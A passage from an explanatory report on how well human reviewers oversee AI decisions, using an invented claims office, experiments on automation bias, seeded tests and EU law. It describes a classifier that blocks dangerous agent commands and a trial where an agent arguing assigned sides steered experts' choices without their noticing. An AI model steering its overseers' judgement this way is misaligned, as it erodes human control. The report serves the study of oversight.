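x(α − E) > yα(1 − E).

The left side is what her work adds when she decides, and the right side is what it adds when she is only a backup. If E is at least as large as α, the left side is zero or negative and the system should decide. (A special case worked out in the 2020 working paper turns the ratio of x to y upside down, and so favours the system too often.)

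Suppose B and b equal 1, effort costs e²/2, E is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The examiner's effort is then 0.9 if she has the final say and 0.5 if the system does. If her favourite project is worth 90% as much to the office as the office's own favourite (α = 0.9), the office's expected payoff is 0.86 when she has the final say and 0.725 when the system does. If α is 0.6, the payoffs are 0.59 and 0.65. The office does better by giving her the final say when α is above about 0.69.

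In the same model, a less reliable AI can be worth having. The next table keeps α at 0.9 and β at 0.2 and varies the AI system.

| System's chance of finding the answer (E) | Examiner's effort if she decides | Office's payoff if she decides | Examiner's effort if the system decides | Office's payoff if the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.864 | 0.70 | 0.741 |
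| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.910 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

Here the office does slightly better with a system that succeeds 30% of the time than with one that succeeds 50% of the time, and better still with no AI. Only a very good system beats having no AI, and such a system should decide alone. The example assumes that without AI the examiner makes full effort and always finds the answer. Real examiners don't, so the case for doing without AI is weaker than the top row suggests.

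Athey and colleagues also considered an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes proposes projects that the examiner particularly dislikes. She works harder to avoid having to accept them, and the office can gain if the bad proposals hurt her much more than they hurt it. In a claims office, bad proposals would also hurt claimants, who are not in the model. A manager who made the system worse on purpose would struggle to justify that to a claimant whose reviewer missed the mistake.

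### Recruiters and fact-checkers

The best-known test of this idea, now mainly of historical interest, is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from the early 2020s. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

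Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below combine the average for recruiters without AI with his estimates of how much each AI changed it.

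| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent much longer on each application, a statistically strong difference. Accuracy differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

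Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the 85% AI would have beaten both groups of recruiters who had imperfect AI if nobody had changed its recommendations. Going by the table, roughly seven in ten departures from its advice were mistakes, so too little attention was only part of the problem.

Collins also noticed that the two groups' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording could have caused the effect. He doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but was more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

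A larger experiment, which shares two researchers with the radiology study, supports that guess. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false. But this reduced accuracy too little to justify hiding or blurring the AI's advice, so the experiment doesn't support choosing a worse AI to keep people alert.

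Agarwal and colleagues then compared roles with 2,000 new participants. People who decided every case with the AI's advice were right 72.3% of the time and took about 45 seconds per statement. Under exception review, where the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its advice, accuracy rose to 74.9% and the average time across all statements fell to about 20 seconds. Withholding the AI's advice on the remaining cases made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 74.7%. Exception review did better here mainly because people gave too much weight to their own opinions when the AI was confident and usually right.

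GPT-4o is now an old model. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the accuracy of decisions made with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, assuming that people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. Exception review would raise this to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the statements instead of 46%. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. An organisation with a system this good would therefore make more errors, as well as pay more in wages, if people decided every case, at least on tasks like this one, where people have little information that the system lacks.

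### Paying for attention

An organisation that still needs people to check a very reliable system could pay them for accuracy, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes more expensive as the system improves. In the simplest case, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort rises at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. Reducing errors from 6% to 1% therefore makes the minimum pay six times as high. More elaborate payment rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy.

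When the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything scores 99%, so careful work can earn her a reward on only one claim in a hundred. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. If the claims office planted errors in 3% of files, a careful reviewer would have three chances of a bonus in every hundred claims, however good the system became. Reviewing 300 planted errors a month would take 60 hours and cost $2,500 in wages, plus the bonuses. The scheme fails if reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones, and the office must make sure that no planted error reaches a claimant.

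Bastani and Cachon of the Wharton business school had earlier identified the problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying the better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. The invented system, with error rates of 2% on one kind of claim and 22% on the other, would be easier to oversee than one that got 6% of both kinds wrong, provided the office can tell the two kinds apart.

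### What the effort model leaves out

In the model of Athey and colleagues, an examiner who finds the answer is never mistaken about it. Suppose instead that she is right only 84% of the time, as the claims office's examiners are on unusual claims, and that a mistake is worth nothing. If α is 0.9 and her effort is unchanged, the office's payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.73 when she has authority, and from 0.725 to 0.69 when the system has it. The advantage of giving her authority shrinks from 0.135 to about 0.04, and it would disappear if she were right only 75% of the time. The model also covers a single decision, so it leaves out any improvement in her skill with practice or decline without it.

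Liability is missing too. An examiner who may lose her job over a bad approval has a reason to read the file whichever project she prefers, but also a reason to protect herself, perhaps by asking for more documents on every large claim. That would increase her measured effort without necessarily improving the decisions.

The model treats staff who care about the result in an odd way. If the examiner values the office's favourite project as much as her own, β equals 1, and she puts in no more effort with the final say than she would without it. She is content with whatever the system finds, so she leaves the work to it. Some employees may behave like this, but others would not sign a refusal they had not read, because they think the claimant deserves a proper hearing, and the model's payoffs do not include that motive.

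People also care how they look to others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which some workers knew that others could see their use of AI. These workers followed its recommendations less often and took about 10% longer, though the evidence for the extra time is weak. They were no better at recognising wrong recommendations, and the effect was similar to randomly overriding 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have followed. A claims office that monitored how often its reviewers agreed with the system might get slower reviews and more overrides without catching more mistakes.

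## Testing whether human review works

The staffing figures show how much time reviewers in the claims office would have, but not how many mistakes they would correct. For that, the office needs the catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, and the wrong-override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both, while one who makes many changes may correct many errors but also make many correct decisions wrong.

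### How good reviewers have to be

Suppose the system decides N cases and gets a fraction e of them wrong. Reviewers with catch rate c leave Ne(1 − c) of those errors standing. The system also gets N(1 − e) cases right, and reviewers with wrong-override rate w spoil N(1 − e)w of them. The number of errors after review is therefore

N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w].

Without review there would be Ne errors. Review helps only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, so Nec must be larger than N(1 − e)w. Rearranged, this is

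c/w > (1 − e)/e.

In the invented office the system gets 6% of claims wrong, so there are about 15.7 correct claims for every wrong one (0.94 ÷ 0.06). Review therefore reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than about 15.7 times the wrong-override rate. The system alone makes 600 errors a month, and reviewers who wrongly change 1% of the correct claims add 94. If they catch 30% of the system's errors, they remove 180 and the total falls to 514. If they catch only 13.6%, they remove 82 and the total rises to 612.

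The required ratio is 49 for ordinary claims, where the system is wrong 2% of the time, and about 3.5 for unusual ones, where it is wrong 22% of the time. The table applies the same two catch rates to each kind of claim, with w at 1%.

| Invented figures, errors per month (rounded) | AI alone | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 160 | 190 | 217 |
| Unusual claims | 440 | 324 | 396 |
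| All claims | 600 | 514 | 612 |

Both the better and the weaker reviewers make decisions on ordinary claims worse and decisions on unusual claims better. If the office reviewed only the unusual claims, total errors would be 484 with the better reviewers and 556 with the weaker ones. It would make fewer errors while reviewing a fifth as many files, provided it could tell which claims were unusual.

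The condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. If the system got only 1% of claims wrong, the required ratio would be 99, so reviewers who wrongly overrode 1% of its correct decisions would have to catch 99% of its errors to correct as many decisions as they made wrong.

The condition changes if some mistakes cost more than others. If an error that reviewers correct costs L and one that they introduce costs M, review reduces the total cost of errors when

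c/w > (1 − e)M/(eL).

If the errors reviewers correct are mostly wrongful refusals, at $2,000 each, and the errors they introduce are mostly wrongful payments, at $200 each, the required ratio falls from 15.7 to about 1.6. A catch rate of 13.6% is then easily enough.

Wrong overrides can be much more common than 1%, as they were among Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate AI. Each decision had only two possible answers, so his figures for agreement and accuracy are enough to estimate both rates. For every 100 applications, the recruiters corrected about eight of the AI's 15 errors but also changed about 18 of its 85 correct answers. Their catch rate was therefore about 51% and their wrong-override rate about 22%. The ratio of the first to the second was 2.4, and it needed to be at least 5.7 to avoid lowering accuracy.

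The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists often overrode the AI's confident predictions.

### People and dangerous commands

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An examiner makes an error of commission if she signs a wrong refusal, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged receipt because the summary doesn't mention it.

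In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, measured a catch rate directly. Its Claude Code agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a separate piece of software called a classifier makes the check instead, and blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

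Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

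The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode would have let through. If a person had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, and had behaved as the testers did, the number of blocked commands would have risen from 937 to 943.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points. Some of the drop may be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, perhaps because they clicked quickly.

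The study's setting is a bigger weakness than chance, since with 1,053 testers the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than people at work. On the other hand, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier to catch than a wrong insurance payment that looks like a right one.

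The study also leaves out half of the formula, the rates at which the testers and auto mode blocked safe commands. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and the check blocks 1% of safe ones (both figures are invented). It would then stop about 11 safe commands for every dangerous one. That may be acceptable, since a blocked safe command usually delays work by only a few minutes, but nobody can judge the tradeoff without the actual rate. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were correct.

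Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in a product announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, and it advertises that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a moderately unfair test to explain.

The company's evidence from real use is weaker. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

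Anthropic also found that users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude Code's plans. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and can compare it with what they wanted, whereas they get dozens of permission prompts during a task, most of them probably harmless. An office could apply this by asking examiners to approve a rule for handling hail claims instead of approving 300 hail claims one at a time. But people may reject a plan because they would like something different, so the 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that they are good at finding errors in plans.

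### When neither answer is wrong

Catch rates only make sense where there is a right answer. Many decisions in expert work have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make those decisions themselves when an agent does the rest of the work.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic released in October 2026. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, data about an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommended either extending it to every farm or discontinuing it.

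Four choices came up on the way:

- whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants did not know about the coin flip. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option. According to the German website KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

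Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, and chance could explain it (p = 0.069). But the indirect effect may have been large. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who kept the last decision for a person but let the agent advise on the earlier steps could lose most of her control over the result.

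Most participants did not notice or did not mention this influence. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence. An office that surveyed its examiners would also miss some of that influence.

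Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the participants may have been persuaded by good arguments. They also had reasons to trust it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The agent improved work that somebody could check, but it also settled the choice between the two options, which nobody could check.

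The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The largest limitation is that they told the agent to take a side, which a commercial agent would not normally be told to do. But agents favour some options even without such instructions. As KIberblick also reports, an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many insurers used one model, they might all value claims the same way and take their agreement as confirmation that they were right.

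Anthropic's commercial interest is less of a worry in this trial, because a company that sells agents gains little from showing that experts defer to them without noticing. The lower rate of flaws deserves more suspicion because it would do more to help Anthropic sell its agents.

### Explanations that persuade

Many organisations hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the AI system's output comes with an explanation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-expert volunteers, and the proposals were entries to a 2024 global health competition run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked without AI, while others saw an AI recommendation to pass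 or reject each proposal, with or without a written rationale.

Lane and colleagues compared people evaluating proposals without AI, with AI recommendations alone, and with recommendations plus rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales increased agreement with the AI but didn't improve decisions further. There were also signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

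A later version of the paper seems to report worse results for explanations, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone. In that account, recommendations without explanations brought evaluators closer to the judgement of four experts, but adding a rationale removed the improvement because evaluators wrongly rejected more proposals. The versions differ on whether explanations did harm, but explanations did not help in either. The experts' judgement is also only a proxy for the truth, since nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

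People may not look at explanations. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a lending experiment by Alex Chan in which about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores but only about 45% chose to see the reasons for them. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid the reasons, especially if the reasons might involve race or gender. An insurer that pays examiners by the number of claims they close should likewise expect them to avoid explanations more often.

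### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest number for a manager to collect. Reviewers in the invented office who catch 30% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct claims override the system 274 times a month. But other reviewers could make the same number of overrides with a very different mix of errors caught and correct claims wrongly changed.

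| Invented figures, per month | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override is right | 274 | 274 | 0 | 326 |
| Catch rate 30%, wrong-override rate 1% | 274 | 180 | 94 | 514 |
| Catch rate 13.6%, wrong-override rate 2% | 274 | 82 | 192 | 710 |
| Every override is wrong | 274 | 0 | 274 | 874 |

A manager who set a target of 274 overrides would not learn which row she was in, and reviewers could meet the target by changing claims at random.

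McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Agreement rates have the same weakness, since reviewers may reach the AI's answer on their own. In Okoone's account of the innovation experiment, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, while evaluators who never saw them made the same decision 54% of the time. Only the difference of about 21 points is evidence of the AI's influence.

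People can also change how they supervise. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work for long periods without approving each step, but they interrupt it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Counting only the approval requests that users reject would miss those interruptions.

The override rate becomes informative once the office knows the system's error rate. If reviewers change 0.5% of the month's 10,000 claims, they change 50. Even if every change is right, they catch only 50 of the 600 errors, or about 8%. A very low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, but a higher rate wouldn't be proof that it works, because the changes could be wrong.

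### Running a seeded test

The planted errors that Yin and colleagues would pay reviewers to correct can also serve to measure the catch rate. In a seeded test, the office places them among real cases and counts how many the reviewers correct. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands was a seeded test with one seed per person. A claims office could run its own in six steps:

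1. Collect errors that the system has really made, for example from the claims that examiners decided again in a random sample. Invented errors tend to be too obvious.
2. Choose seeds in the same proportions as the real errors. In this office, that means about 27% ordinary claims and 73% unusual ones.
3. Put the seeds into the normal queue at the normal pace, spread over different reviewers, days and hours.
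4. Make sure the software cannot pay or refuse a seeded claim, whatever the reviewer does.
5. Count a seed as caught only if the reviewer reaches the right decision. Replacing one wrong payment with another doesn't count.
6. Record how long each review took and how many files the reviewer had already seen that day.

Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which files are seeds. A secret test would probably damage trust once somebody discovered it.

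The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of d on either side at 95% confidence, the office needs about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/d².

If an organisation expects reviewers to catch 30% of errors and wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 323 test cases that each contain an error (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05²). At 12 minutes each, the reviews take about 65 hours and cost roughly $2,700.

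This many seeds is enough to measure the office as a whole, but not each reviewer. With 13 reviewers, each would see about 25 seeds, and the margin of error for one person would be about 18 percentage points. A manager who dismissed the lowest-scoring reviewer would often be punishing bad luck. For ordinary claims, which have only 86 seeds, the margin would be about ten points.

The office also needs the wrong-override rate, w. It could ask other examiners to decide again each claim where a reviewer changed the system's answer, without telling them which answer was the system's. With 274 overrides a month, at 36 minutes each, this takes about 164 hours if one examiner looks at each claim. Because examiners make mistakes too, two should look at each claim, and a senior colleague should settle any disagreement. The office can then estimate w by dividing the number of wrong changes by the number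 of claims the system got right.

Suppose the test gives a catch rate of 25% and a wrong-override rate of 2%, a ratio of 12.5. That is below the break-even ratio of 15.7 for reviewing every claim, so doing that does harm. It is well above the break-even ratio of 3.5 for unusual claims, so the same people should keep reviewing those.

A seeded test can still overestimate how well reviewers catch errors. The seeds come from errors that somebody has already found, and errors that nobody ever notices are probably harder to catch. Seeding also makes errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert. The result goes out of date when the software changes, new kinds of claim arrive, or examiners lose skill through lack of practice, so an office cannot rely on a single test for long.

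Seeded tests don't work for judgement calls, because there is no error to plant. An office could copy the October trial instead. It might take closed files on which two valuations are acceptable, have the system recommend one at random, and ask examiners to decide. The system's influence is the share of examiners who choose a valuation when the system recommends it, minus the share who choose it when the system recommends the other one. Because the files are closed, the random recommendations don't affect any claimant's payment.

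### Remedies for deference

One common suggestion is that reviewers should judge the case before they see the system's output. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before it shows theirs and the system's side by side, with the differences highlighted. The tool's design is not evidence that this approach works, but there is some experimental support for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, including having them decide first. With these designs, people relied less on wrong advice than they did with ordinary explanations. The designs that helped most were also the ones people liked least, which is a practical problem for any office whose staff can find a way around them.

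The October trial is a reason not to expect too much from judging first. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one. That is less than the 86% who followed the agent overall, so having a view first may offer some protection, although the people who formed an early view may simply have been more confident. Judging first also takes an examiner 36 minutes per claim instead of 12, so the office would again need 40 people. It makes more sense for decisions with serious consequences, or for a random sample of claims. Using it on a sample also records what the examiner thought before the system influenced her.

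Another idea is for the system to present the case for both sides. An examiner would see the best case for paying a claim and the best case for refusing it, with no recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, which fits their finding that their agent influenced people by making the case for only one option. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) directly tested a system that gave people evidence for and against each possibility instead of a recommendation. People's decisions did not improve significantly, and they made little use of the evidence. Showing both sides might still reduce the system's influence on judgement calls, where the aim is for the person to make her own choice rather than get a known answer right, but it may not raise the catch rate.

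The best experimental result comes from giving reviewers a coarser signal, one that contains less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications and paid them a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's full risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

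The AI alone would have changed its decision at the 50% threshold, and the theory predicted that this threshold would work best. Specialists who saw only a yes-or-no signal based on it were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

Giving reviewers less information can help because people misuse the extra detail. Suppose an AI estimates that a loan applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, and the best decision is to approve. A specialist who distrusts the estimate may refuse. If she is shown only that the chance is above 50%, she can't tell this applicant from one with a 90% chance, whom she would approve, so she is more likely to approve both.

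This remedy makes people follow the AI more, so it mainly reduces wrong overrides. That was the right aim in the experiment, because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the yes-or-no signal closed 40% of the gap between specialists with the full score and an ideal decision-maker, or four points out of ten. Simply following the AI would have closed the whole gap. An examiner who knows about a dishonest garage does have extra information, but if she sees only "pay" or "refuse", she can't tell which claims are close enough for it to matter. Coarser signals are therefore a good choice where the law or company policy requires a person to decide but she has little to add. They are risky where the office relies on her to catch errors.

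In theory, adding an independent second reviewer would raise the catch rate. Suppose two reviewers each catch 30% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct claims, and either can change a decision. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 51% of errors and wrongly change about 2% of correct claims. If both review all 10,000 claims, 481 errors remain, compared with 514 for one reviewer, and the review takes twice the work. If both review only the unusual claims and the system decides the rest, about 407 errors remain in total, and the review takes 800 hours a month, compared with 2,000 for one reviewer checking every claim.

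The calculation depends on the two readers making unrelated mistakes, and they may not. If both read the same AI summary, both will miss whatever it leaves out. In the study of dangerous commands, for example, testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the second check was weakest where it was needed. Breast-screening programmes in Europe have long had two radiologists read each scan, but they look at the scan itself. To get the same benefit, a claims office would have to give its second reader the original documents without showing her the system's proposal or her colleague's decision.

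Hiring reviewers with more expertise may help with errors but not with judgement calls. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who did the same data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and finished less as a result. The sample is so small that these findings are suggestive at best. By contrast, 凤凰网 reports that in the October trial neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Expertise may help people recognise a wrong answer without making them more likely to ask for an alternative to a defensible one.

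## What the law requires of human oversight

If the invented claims office finds that its reviewers introduce more errors than they correct on ordinary claims, its managers might want the system to settle those claims alone. Whether the law allows this depends on where the claimants live. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes without a person. UK law now mostly allows them if claimants can have a person review the decision, and some US states reserve certain health insurance decisions for doctors. None of these laws sets a minimum share of the system's errors that human reviewers must catch.

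### Europe's restriction on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation responsible for the personal data. It may automate such a decision only if:

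- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person explicitly consents

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

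The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder to avoid the law by having somebody sign at the end, a way out that the word "solely" seems to offer. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

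The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked. The judges also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the judges left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

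In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan but SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the ruling attaches legal duties to real authority.

The ruling's meaning is less clear for an examiner who approves proposals from her own employer's system. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering decisions in which people take part but almost always follow the score. That is a natural reading, but the judges relied heavily on a gap between two companies, where one made the decision and the other knew how the score was produced. An insurer that runs its own system has no such gap, because it makes the decision and can also find out how the system reached its proposal.

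Article 22 of the GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated, but regulators have tried to. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) found that European and British guidance on the GDPR required more than a "token gesture". Reviewers needed the competence and authority to change the result, and had to weigh the system's output with all other available information. Under the guidance, regulators should also treat a system's decisions as solely automated if people agreed with it too often.

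That warning is hard to apply to an accurate system. The claims office's system is right on 94% of claims, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 94% of the time, and 98% of the time on ordinary claims. A regulator who took frequent agreement as proof of rubber-stamping would wrongly fault her. It would be fairer to look at how long she spends on each file, whether she opens the original documents, and how she does in a seeded test.

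### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. They fall on two organisations: the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

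- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, providers supply the tools for oversight and deployers supply the people who use them.

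Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it, may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

All five items on the list are abilities, and an overseer could have them all and still approve nearly everything. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak requirement, because Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system's output.

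These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

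The oversight requirements would not apply to the claims office. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, says the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover. The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used only for managing claims from this category. A welfare office that used similar software to grant or refuse essential benefits would fall under a different high-risk category, point 5(a) in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The legal duty therefore depends on how the software is used, and two offices with the same software and error rates may have quite different obligations.

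### The United Kingdom

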